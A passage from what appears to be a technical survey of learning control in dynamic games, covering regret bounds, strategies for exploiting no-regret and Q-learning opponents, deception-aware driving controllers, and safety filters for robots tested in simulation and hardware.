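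Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos's result requires persistent excitation, meaning that the data must vary enough in the actions of both players. This is a strange condition for a zero-sum game because it requires the opponent to help the controller learn. An opponent who wanted to win would have no reason to add noise for the controller's benefit, or to take its policy from the shared model. Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos list a better justification of the condition as future work. Their result is better suited to a designer who controls both players in training than to one whose system faces an unknown opponent.

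Players can avoid experimenting during the game if they have suitable recordings from before it. *Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics*, which proved that a game built from data can have the same feedback equilibria as the true one, specifies how rich the recordings must be. If the players' actions have m components in total and the state has n, the recordings must contain mL + n linearly independent stretches of length L, where L is longer than the planning horizon plus a short initial period used to infer the state. For the two robots on the cart, planning ten steps ahead requires L = 12 and therefore 25 independent stretches. A single recording needs at least 36 steps to contain that many, and both robots must vary their pushes during it.

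In a game without an end, the players can plan a fixed number of steps ahead, make one move, and plan again. The paper proves that the total costs approach those of the matching equilibrium as the planning horizon grows, provided all players use this scheme and know each other's costs. It also gives a good reason to prefer old recordings to experiments during play. Early steps matter most when future costs are discounted, so a player may depart from the planned experiments to lower its own costs.

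### When every player learns at once

The opponent may also be a learning system. Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, assuming very little about the other players' objectives. Each player knows the basic dynamics and the effect of its own action, and starts with a controller that keeps the system stable. After each step, it subtracts the motion it can explain by these from the motion it observed, which leaves the combined effect of the other players and the disturbances. The player then adjusts how it responds to recent values of this remainder, moving in the direction that would have lowered its cost.

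If the other players' actions stay within a fixed bound, each player's regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against the best fixed linear policy in hindsight from a suitable class of stable policies. Barakat and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in general. They acknowledge that the bound on the others' actions is restrictive, because one player's stabilising controller does not ensure it.

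The benchmark also measures how well another policy would have done if the other players had kept to their recorded actions. This repeats the mistake of the early driving software in the truck scene. If a driver cuts in every time and the car brakes every time, the car has no regret, even if the driver would have stayed back had the car held its speed.

*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies players who do not know that they have opponents. Each player fits a model of the world that contains only itself, computes the best policy for that model, and runs it with some probing noise for a while before fitting again. Although the model leaves out the other players, it still captures their reactions if they keep their policies fixed between fits, because those reactions then look like part of the dynamics. The player's new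 policy is then close to the best response to the policies the others were just using.

Under suitable conditions, the policies converge to the Nash equilibrium that fully informed players would reach. At the best rate in the theorem, the error falls roughly as t^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps. In the simulations, two firms choose how much to produce while the market price adjusts gradually. Each simulation ran for about 720 million steps, which would take a robot more than two years at ten steps a second.

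The conditions are that the system stays stable under every combination of policies the players are allowed to use, and that best responses bring the players closer to equilibrium each time. Chu and colleagues also tested cases that broke these conditions, with 200 runs of each. When the system was unstable under some allowed combinations, the price grew without limit in 52 percent of runs. In a market of four firms where best responses overshot the equilibrium, every run oscillated indefinitely. That market appeared to have only one equilibrium, so the oscillation did not come from disagreement over which one to play.

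Both failures can occur together in the hilltop version of the cart game, where the cart tends to roll away and the two gains must add up to more than 2. If the partner uses the gain k′, a robot's best gain is

k = (2 − k′) + √((2 − k′)² + 1)

Suppose both robots start at 1.6, close to the even-handed equilibrium of 1.549, and each repeatedly switches to its best response to the other's last gain. Their gains both move through 1.48, 1.65, 1.41, 1.75, 1.27, 1.96, 1.04 and 2.35 to 0.71, where the total is 1.42 and the cart rolls away. At every step, each robot has perfectly learned the policy its partner last used, but the partner changes it at the same time. If the robots take turns to update instead, they settle in an equilibrium where one of them does nearly all the work. Taking turns also requires an agreement, which two machines from the same manufacturer could have but a controller facing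 a stranger does not.

The table sets out what each result needs and what it proves.

| Work | What the learner does not know | What the other players must do | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchin and colleagues | The opponent's costs, policy and input strength | Stay within a known bound of one linear policy | Stability against every strategy not ruled out; a near-best reply if excitation persists |
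| Vamvoudakis and Lewis | The others' policies | Use the same learning rule | Stability, and convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium if excitation persists |
| Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos | All the dynamics | Use the same algorithm and add noise | Regret of order √T with high probability |
| *Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics* | The dynamics and the state | Have known costs and plan the same way | The same equilibria as the known game; costs converge as the planning horizon grows |
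| Barakat and colleagues | The disturbances, future costs and others' actions | Keep their actions bounded | Regret of order √T, with the others' moves held fixed |
| Chu and colleagues | The dynamics and the existence of other players | Learn in the same way | Convergence to the Nash equilibrium under two stability conditions |

### Why low regret is not safety

Regret adds up losses over time, so a long run of good performance can offset a disaster. Suppose a crash adds 100 units of loss relative to the benchmark, and a theorem limits regret over T steps to √T. Over 10,000 steps the limit is 100, which allows one crash. Over a million steps it allows ten, although the average extra loss is only 0.001 per step. All ten crashes could happen early, when the learner knows least.

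A designer can't solve this by making the cost of a crash infinite, because the proofs require limits on how costs grow. Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos use quadratic costs, and Barakat and colleagues limit how steeply the cost may rise. Neither result includes a failure set. The benchmark itself may be unsafe, because it is chosen only for its low cost. The guarantee may also hold only with some probability. In their simulation, Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos allow a 20 percent chance that the confidence region misses the true model.

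Stability is a stronger property than convergence, but it doesn't guarantee safety. A stable robot arm eventually returns to its target, but it could hit the person it is helping on the way there. Convergence guarantees even less about what happens in the meantime.

The set-membership method is the easiest of these to combine with a safety analysis, because the strategies still consistent with the data bound the opponent's action. In the cart example, θ lies between 0.35 and 0.55, and the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size. At x = 1, the sum of the opponent's push and the disturbance therefore lies between −0.65 and −0.25. A designer can use that range in the Isaacs equation to compute a safety value against the worst push within it. The range narrows as data arrive, so the controller can safely do more, as long as the opponent keeps behaving as it did when the data were collected.

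## When the opponent exploits the learning

An opponent who knows that a controller is learning from their behaviour can choose what it learns. In the earlier cart example, the cart moves as dx/dt = u − θx + w, where w is at most 0.1, and the controller picks the best gain against the least helpful θ it has not ruled out. If the designer now allows any θ from −1 to 3, the first gain is 2.41. The opponent sets θ = 2.5, which helps the controller a lot. One measurement at x = 1 narrows the range to between 2.4 and 2.6, and the controller lowers its gain to 0.2.

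The opponent then switches to θ = −1. The total k + θ is now −0.8, so the distance from the mark grows as e^(0.8t) and doubles in about 0.9 seconds. In the earlier example, where the controller relied less on the opponent's help and kept a gain of 0.71, the distance grew only as e^(0.29t) after the same switch. The cart therefore moves away from the mark faster after the switch if the opponent helped more beforehand.

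Unless the cart is within about 0.03 of the mark, the next measurement contradicts the learned range and leaves the set of possible strategies empty. The empty set clearly signals the switch, but only after it has happened. If the controller can push with a force of at most 1.5, it can only bring the cart back from distances below 1.5, because the opponent pushes harder than that at greater distances. After a switch at x = 1, the cart passes 1.5 in half a second. A controller that returns to its cautious gain before then will recover the cart, but a slower one will lose it permanently, even if it has identified the new strategy perfectly.

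Engineers have designed such switches. *Estimation-Based Solutions to Incomplete Information Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Woodbury, 2019) proposes a procedure for finding deceptive strategies that an evader can use against an adaptive interceptor.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study how much a player, the optimizer, can gain by knowing its opponent's learning rule. The opponent is a no-regret learner, which over a long game earns almost as much per round as it would have by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. They compare the optimizer's gains with its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to one strategy against a player who replies optimally.

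This is their example, with the learner's small payoff for Top and Left set to 0.1. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the optimizer −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

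Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 50. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left's total falls to 0 over the next 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is about −450 because of the first half, and it only catches up at the end. The optimizer therefore earns 2 per round for about 450 rounds, or 900 in total.

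The learner finishes with a total of 0, as would a player who chose Middle or Right throughout. It therefore has no regret, although switching from Right to Middle in the second half would have earned it about 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that this works against every mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions with high past payoffs.

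### Learning rules that resist manipulation

The optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value by a lasting amount per round if the learner has only two actions, if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, or if the learner has no swap regret. Swap regret measures how much a player would have gained by replacing every play of one action with another, such as every Right with Middle. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why having no swap regret protects the learner. A no-swap-regret learner keeps separate records for the rounds in which it played each action, so after moving to Right it starts collecting fresh evidence and soon finds that Middle is better. A known procedure converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret algorithm.

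The protection can take a long time to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the Stackelberg value is 0, but a leader can earn r/ε per round from a learner whose average regret is still r, where ε is a small payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.005, the leader earns 0.5 per round. If average regret falls as 1/√T, the learner needs 40,000 rounds to reduce it even to 0.005. Hartline also notes that games with private information or several moves need conditions stronger than no swap regret. Steering a vehicle involves many moves, so the result for simple matrix games does not automatically apply to a vehicle controller.

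Finding the best way to exploit a learner can be computationally hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner. This gives a designer little protection, because an attacker only needs a profitable plan, such as the two-step plan in the example.

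In zero-sum games, the optimizer's total gain above the value of the game is at most the learner's regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis distinguish two sources of this gain. One comes from the time the learner takes to abandon bad actions and scales as 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The other comes from the learner's delayed reaction to changes in play and scales as ηT, where T is the number of rounds. No learning rate removes both. Over 10,000 rounds, 1/η and ηT both equal 100 when η is 0.01. Raising η to 0.1 cuts 1/η to 10 but raises ηT to 1,000.

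### Steering the learner as a control problem

An optimizer planning against a mean-based learner needs to know little more than the total payoff so far for each of the learner's actions. Deng and colleagues therefore treat those totals as a state that the optimizer steers, so manipulating the learner becomes an ordinary control problem.

*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) solves a problem of this kind for Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate of the payoff from each action. After playing an action, it moves that action's estimate 5 percent of the way towards the payoff it received and leaves the others unchanged. It favours actions with higher estimates so strongly that a lead of 0.05 makes one action about 150 times as likely as another. An opponent who knows the learning rule and the payoffs, and sees every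 action, can calculate the estimates exactly. The paper divides the possible values of the estimates into a grid and uses dynamic programming to find the opponent's best policy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two Q-learners tested in this game cooperated 95 percent of the time. A strategic player facing a Q-learner reduced this to 60 percent by getting the learner to cooperate while the strategic player defected, and raised its own score from 0.1041 to 0.2051. In a random zero-sum game with four actions per player, the strategic player's score rose from 0.4465 to 0.5340.

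Steering can also help the learners. When a strategic player shared the goals of two Q-learners, the average score of all three rose from 0.1593 to 0.2396. When its goals opposed theirs, each learner's score fell from 0.1470 to 0.0810. The same approach applies to experience-weighted attraction, a model of human learning that combines rewards received with rewards forgone, because a strategic player can also track that model's score for each action.

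An opponent can also corrupt the experiments a learner uses to gather data. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) studies a pricing game in which each firm adds a small, regular oscillation to its price and watches how its profit changes. A rival who knows the frequency and size of a firm's oscillation can copy it into its own price. The victim then attributes the effect of the rival's price to its own price.

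In their three-firm example, the deceiver's profit rose from 950.7 to 1,200, and the victim raised its price from 47.9 to about 62. The profit gain is probably overstated, because one entry in the printed equations does not match the listed parameters, which imply an honest profit of about 1,071. The mechanism doesn't depend on that entry. Prices still settle, so the victim sees no instability that would alert it to the deception. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (Tang and Krstic, 2025) shows that a player who can measure others' random signals as they happen can exploit those too, so random experiments are not a sure defence.

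### How much a deceiver must spend

A deceiver usually has to give something up to mislead a learner. In the cart example, the opponent had to do useful work before it could do harm. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) measures this trade-off in a game where a leader sets incentives for a follower whose preferences depend on one private number, its type. The leader estimates the type from noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower wants the leader to believe a different number, which in one version of the game is three times the true one. To create that false belief, the follower must deviate from the action that is best for it now.

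Let C be the follower's budget for these departures over T rounds, measured by their squared size. In the worst case, the regret of the best possible learning rule grows in proportion to

max{ log T, min{ C, T } }

Ignoring constant factors, the leader loses about 9 units over 10,000 rounds with an honest follower, and about 100 with a follower who has a budget of 100. If the follower can use a fixed amount of budget in every round, the leader's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so learning never eliminates the average loss per round.

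The proof uses an imitation argument. Suppose the leader could accurately tell apart two followers with slightly different types. If the first would rather be taken for the second, it could copy the second's behaviour, and the leader would mistake it for the second because it reliably links that behaviour to the second's type. A more accurate learner therefore gives the follower more reason to deceive it.

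Güçlü and colleagues also give a simple rule that achieves the best possible rate even when the budget is unknown. It averages the corrected observations and cuts off any estimate outside the range of possible types. A cleverer estimator can't improve the rate, but a designer could reduce the loss by making deception harder.

### Putting the belief into the game's state

The main response to these problems is to treat the controller's belief as part of the state, so that the safety analysis covers misleading actions as well as directly harmful ones. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for an automated car approaching someone crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who moves across the road in either direction at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who moves in only one direction at up to 8 metres per second.

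The car holds a belief b, which gives each type a probability, and a learning rule updates b after every observation. The analysis assumes that the person's next action is one that at least one sufficiently likely type could take, where "sufficiently likely" means a probability of at least ε. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. Leaving out noise and the car's goal of reaching its destination, the Isaacs equation becomes

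V(x, b) = min{ m(x), max over u, min over d in D(x, b), of V(x′, b′) }

Here D(x, b) is the set of actions that the hypothesis allows, x′ is the next physical state, and b′ is the belief after the car has seen d. Since b′ depends on d, the virtual adversary can choose an action solely to mislead the car. The car can also choose u to make the person reveal information. The car never permanently rules out an unlikely type, and that type's actions return to D as soon as its probability rises above ε.

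With two cars or many possible destinations, the combined state is too large for a grid, so Hu and colleagues train the controller and the adversary with ISAACS. At every simulated step, the program updates the belief with the actual learning rule and replaces any adversary action outside D with one inside it.

In one simulation, the person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a rider to keep the car uncertain. When the car steered left, the person moved up the road to block it, which showed that the person was a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed safely in front, because a pedestrian could not come back fast enough.

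### What the driving tests found

The first test was small enough to solve on a grid. It compared four controllers in 1,000 random trials with ε = 0.2.

| Controller | Failures | Average time | Failures when the person breaks the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Guards against every likely type | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Guards against every type | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
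| Includes the belief in the state | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

While the hypothesis held, the new controller was as safe as the most cautious one and nearly as fast as the least cautious. In the last column, where the person could take actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05, the new controller no longer had a perfect safety record.

The second test used 18 state variables and learned policies. These are the failure rates in 1,000 trials against each kind of opponent:

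| Opponent | Most likely type | Every likely type | Every type | Belief in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that obeys the hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Adversary that may break it | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Adversary that ignores the belief | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Person heading for a destination | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The controller that guarded against every type crashed or ran out of time in more than 80 percent of trials against the three adversaries. The new controller did so in 5.9 percent of trials against the obedient adversary, which is a strong result for ordinary traffic. But its failure rate rose more than sixfold when the adversary could break the hypothesis, and a hostile person has no reason to respect a threshold inside the car's software. The failures against the obedient adversary also show that the guarantee doesn't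 hold when neural networks approximate the solution, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

The third test used a neural network that predicts the paths of other vehicles. Its 64 predicted paths add 192 numbers to the eight that describe the two cars. The adversary learned to shift these predictions with small changes in motion, and the new controller prepared for such shifts by slowing down early. This suggests that the method can run at this scale, but the training covered only one intersection.

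### What the inference hypothesis leaves out

The hypothesis covers an opponent who keeps the car uncertain, but not one who imitates another type completely and then switches. Suppose, as in the small test, the car compares the person's speed with a bell curve centred on the middle of each type's range, which is 0 for the pedestrian and 4 metres per second for the rider. If both curves have a standard deviation of 4 metres per second and a rider stands still, the car's probability that the person is a rider falls from 50 percent to 18 percent after three observations. That is below the 20 percent threshold, so the analysis now protects the car only against pedestrian speeds, although the rider can still set off at 8 metres per second.

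In this example, the rider's probability can't recover while the person moves at a pedestrian's speeds. At 2 metres per second in the rider's direction, the movement fits both types equally well, and at any other pedestrian speed it fits the pedestrian better. The hypothesis therefore rules out the switch that defeated the controller in the cart example.

The designer must also supply a complete list of types, the actions available to each, and a suitable ε. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the learning rule on a large dataset. Recordings of ordinary pedestrians can show how quickly the rule recognises ordinary behaviour, but they contain little about people trying to fool it. With ε at zero, the car always guards against every listed type and gains nothing from learning.

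### Limiting what learning can change

A simpler safeguard is to limit how far the controller may lower its gain. In the cart example, any gain above 1 keeps the cart stable if the opponent switches to θ = −1. The table shows the controller's cost for three gains, starting from x = 1 and using x² + u² as before.

| Gain | Cost while the opponent helps (θ = 2.5) | Cost after a switch to θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
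| 0.2, fully relaxed | 0.19 | No limit |
| 1.1, a fixed minimum | 0.31 | 11.1 |
| 2.41, never relaxed | 0.69 | 2.41 |

The minimum gain gives up some of the benefit of learning, but its cost is still less than half that of never relaxing. It keeps the cart under control after the switch, though the cart returns slowly and could still enter a failure set on the way.

Forgetting old data gives an opponent less time to exploit them. If the learner in the matrix game counted only the last 50 rounds, it would turn to Middle about 25 rounds after the optimizer switched to Bottom. The optimizer would gain about 40 from the switch instead of 900, and would then lose 2 in every further round of Bottom. But forgetting can't stop a switch that comes right after convincing recent data, and it makes the learner's estimates noisier. It may also make the learner easier to study. *Learning Local Stackelberg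 Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) reports that an opponent who does not know a learner's payoffs can test the learner's replies directly if the learner forgets quickly, whereas approximating the Stackelberg value against mean-based learners can take exponentially many rounds.

Keeping the learning rule secret is an even weaker defense, because an opponent can steer a learner by trial and error. The machine did this with people in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment.

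For a system with hostile users, the most dependable of these safeguards is a fixed worst-case filter, separate from the learner, that overrides the controller near the edge of the safe set. In the cart example, suppose the controller can push with a force of at most 1.5, θ can be as low as −1, and the filter takes 0.1 seconds to react. Ignoring disturbances, the distance can grow no faster than e^t while the learned gain is positive. The filter must therefore trigger full force once the cart is 1.36 from the mark. Closer in, the learner can use any positive gain, so a wrong estimate can waste effort but can't make the cart unrecoverable.

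This protection depends on the limit of θ = −1, and the filter must not relax that limit in response to good behaviour by the opponent. The strength of the opponent's motor is a sound basis for the limit because cooperative behaviour doesn't change what the motor can do.

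## Enforcing safety while the system pursues its task

A worst-case filter should override the controller only near the edge of the safe set, because the worst-case policy is useless except for avoiding failure. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that if avoiding failure were all that mattered, we could leave the system switched off. In the car-following example, the follower raises its safety value fastest by braking at 6 metres per second squared, however large the gap is, so a car that always used this policy would stop in the road and stay there.

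### The parts of a safety filter

In their design, a separate task policy proposes each action. The safety filter around it combines a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention rule. The fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards. If it could, the intervention rule allows the action. Otherwise, the rule replaces it with one that passes the check, such as the fallback policy's own action.

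Suppose both cars in the car-following example are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the follower's filter runs ten times a second with full braking as its fallback. For each proposed action, the monitor computes what the safety value would be a tenth of a second later if the leader braked at 8 metres per second squared in the meantime. At a gap of 12 metres, speeding up at 2 metres per second squared would leave a value of about 1 metre, so the filter allows it. The filter stops the car from speeding up at this rate when the gap is below 11.0 metres, and from holding its speed when the gap is below 10.3 metres.

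A simple switch like this gives a rough ride because the car goes from holding its speed to braking as hard as it can. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes a smoother alternative, the control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. For the car, the rule could be that the safety value may fall each second by at most twice its current size. At 20 metres per second, the car could then hold its speed until the gap shrank to 18.3 metres. It would have to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more by 13.3 metres, and at the full 6 only at 8.3 metres. The braking is gentler but starts 8 metres earlier than with the switch.

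### The filter theorem and its proof

Under Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, the filtered system never enters the failure set if it starts in a state where the monitor accepts the fallback's action and the other player keeps to the action bound. This holds whatever the task policy proposes.

They state the theorem without a proof, but the argument is short. Call a state recoverable if the fallback, used from then on, avoids failure against every allowed opponent. The starting state is recoverable because the monitor has just confirmed it. From any recoverable state, one of two things happens:

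- The monitor accepts the proposed action. The next state is then recoverable, because that is what the monitor checks.
- The monitor rejects the action and the fallback acts instead. The next state is again recoverable, because a run that never fails still never fails once its first step is over.

Every later state is therefore recoverable, and no recoverable state is a failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves the second case for a fallback that brings the system into a set of states and can keep it there indefinitely.

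The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, which may be badly trained, still learning, or deceived by its opponent. A filter can therefore protect a learner that an opponent is manipulating. The theorem also holds when the fallback is poor, but if the follower's fallback brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of 25 metres instead of 8.3, and the filter has to intervene much more often.

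The monitor, however, must judge the fallback correctly, a condition that is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of a monitor. Suppose the road is wet and the follower can brake at only 4 m/s², while the monitor still assumes 6 m/s². The filter lets the follower keep its speed until the gap shrinks to 10.3 metres. If both cars then brake as hard as they can, the follower hits the leader after 2.3 seconds at a relative speed of 9 metres per second. Wrongly rejecting an action is much less serious, because it reduces performance somewhat but the fallback still works.

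The proof also does not account for timing. *Physical AI* lists further requirements for a working filter, including up-to-date state estimates, responses within the control deadline, and rules for handing back control without constant switching.

Solving the safety game exactly would give the best possible fallback and monitor. Together they would form a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the safe set.

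### A filter that plays imagined matches

Nobody can compute that exact solution for a walking robot with 36 state variables. A learned safety value can serve as the monitor, but it is a single number from a neural network, and an engineer can't easily tell when it is wrong. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) use a simulator instead in *Gameplay Filters*. They first train a fallback policy and an adversary against each other with an extension of ISAACS. While the robot operates, the filter repeatedly simulates a match from the robot's current state. The simulated robot takes the proposed action and then switches to the fallback, while the adversary pushes it throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within three seconds without falling, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

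In theory, one simulated match is enough, because a fallback that survives the worst adversary also survives all others. In practice, the learned adversary may not be the worst, so even if the simulated robot stays up, a stronger adversary might have toppled it. If the simulated robot falls and the simulator is accurate, an allowed push could topple the real robot too.

The requirement to reach a stable stance also matters. In simulation, the filter kept every run safe even when the researchers shortened the match to 10 steps, a tenth of a second. A version that only required the robot not to fall during the match did worse in short matches than no filter at all, because it approved actions that led to a fall just after the match ended.

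Nguyen and colleagues trained the filter for flat ground and forces of up to 50 newtons on the robot's body. They then pulled the robot, a four-legged Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, with a rope and made it walk over a slope and foam mounds. The filter ran about 3.5 checks a second.

| Test on the S40 | Gameplay filter | Filter using a learned value | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with tugs and no fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
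| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugs withstood, up to about 55 newtons | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs over uneven ground and no fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time over uneven ground, safe runs | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

In every run where the robot fell with the gameplay filter on, the force had peaked at 52.7 newtons or more, just outside the bound. The filter's success on uneven ground is more surprising, because its training included no such terrain. But the robot took two and a half times as long to cross that ground with the filter as with no filter.

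On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter kept 8 of 10 runs safe, including all 5 in which the tugs stayed within the bound, and the robot withstood one tug of 215 newtons. The manufacturer's walking controller kept 7 of 10 runs safe, so the filter's advantage over it was small. With a simple walking policy and no filter, the robot fell every time.

In much harsher simulated tests, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to beat the finished filter and played 1,000 games. Only 3 percent of the games were free of falls, compared with 84 to 89 percent when the pushes were random. The filter that used a learned value stayed safe in only 10 percent of games against this adversary. We can therefore learn little from the tests with a hand-held rope about what a determined attacker could do. Nguyen and colleagues warn against relying on the method alone in systems where a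 failure would be unacceptable.

### Competing without breaking the rules

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not make a robot bad at its task when the robot acts alone. If the robot learns the task with a perfect filter in place and keeps the filter afterwards, the best policy it can learn performs as well as the best safe policy of any kind. This is because the filter changes only unsafe actions, which a safe policy would never take.

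*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to zero-sum games in which a player who breaks a safety rule loses at once. If both players have perfect filters and their policies form a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, then the filtered policies are also an equilibrium of the original game, provided both players choose only among safe policies. This means that a safe opponent cannot exploit either player.

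The proof is by contradiction. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, the filter would pass all of that policy's actions unchanged. The player would then gain from the same switch in the filtered game, which contradicts the assumption that the filtered game is in equilibrium. The argument doesn't cover an opponent who is willing to break the rules. Such an opponent may enter positions from which a skilled rival could force it to lose, but a policy trained only against filtered opponents may never have learned how to force that loss.

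Wu and colleagues tested the idea with two simulated Go2 robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained the filter with MAGICS, then trained the players in a simulator that included it. The filter looks for a safe action close to the proposed one and uses the fallback only if it finds none. Wu and colleagues compared this approach with methods that use a single policy for both safety and winning, and tested each of those methods with and without the same filter added at deployment. Arrows in the table show the change from adding the filter. The last column comes from a second game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

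| How training handled safety | Games won | Games without a violation | Games won, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter present throughout | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% |

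Adding the filter at deployment made the other robots safer in the first game but hardly changed how often they won. They had learned their tactics without it, so they kept proposing unsafe moves, which the filter replaced with moves that served no tactic. A robot that trains with the filter experiences the effect of each override and learns plans that rarely trigger one. In the attack-and-defence game, adding the filter late was often harmful, and the method that ends the episode at a violation lost 22 percentage points.

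Wu and colleagues also estimated exploitability, defined here as the share of games a policy's strongest opponent wins minus the share that opponent loses. It was 0.11 for the policy trained with the filter and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the others. Without draws, 0.11 means that the strongest opponent won about 55 percent of games, and 0.54 means 77 percent. The opponents were the other policies in the tournament. Some had no filter, so the policy was also hard to exploit for players that the theorem does not cover, but none had trained specifically to beat it. The gameplay filter's fall to 3 percent shows how much difference such training can make.

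The researchers then had a real robot play attack and defence against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot scored in 70 percent of its attacks and held the person off in 70 percent of its defences. It avoided violations in 80 percent of attacking trials and 90 percent of defending ones. The best of the other methods avoided violations in 60 percent of attacking trials. That is a difference of only two trials, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

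If the filter were perfect and every game started in the safe set, there would be no violations. In simulation there was a violation in one of every ten games, so at least one of these conditions failed. The filter is a learned approximation, and Wu and colleagues say nobody has yet extended the theorem to imperfect filters. The starting positions may also have been outside the safe set. On such a small field, an equally fast robot that doesn't avoid crashing might corner the other. In that case no state is safe, as in the example of the car between two adversarial drivers. The experiments are good evidence for training with the filter in place, but they don't show that the resulting policies have the property that the theorem describes.

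### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter that works from camera images depends on a learned world model, which can be wrong. One common safeguard is to train several prediction networks and treat a situation as risky when their predictions differ. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) show this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still matched, and the car crashed.

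Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the model's mistakes directly. At each step, it compares the internal state the model predicted with the one inferred from the latest image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction and bases its decision on the lowest safety value within that radius. When the car reached the slippery zone, the errors rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

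The radius covers all but a certain share of past errors. In the experiments, this share started at 20 percent, fell by 4 percentage points whenever a new error exceeded the radius, and rose by 1 point otherwise. A fixed maximum keeps the radius from growing to include states that make no physical sense. The filter starts at that maximum and relaxes as it gathers data.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded motions, some successful and some failed, in 480 runs across four filters. All the filters rescued many of the failing motions under familiar conditions. When the images reached the filter late, the best competing filter rescued only half as many as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per decision, roughly twice as long as the others but within the robot's 67-millisecond cycle.

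A theorem limits how often the error can exceed the radius, but the bound is loose. For a run of 100 steps with the settings from the hardware test, it guarantees with a probability of at least 75 percent that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 62 percent of steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts making recovery moves that are absent from the calibration data. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of safety.

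The filter reacts only after a prediction has failed. That is often soon enough for a slippery floor, which affects the car immediately, but it may be too late against a hostile person who, like the opponent in the cart example, behaves well until the controller has become less cautious.

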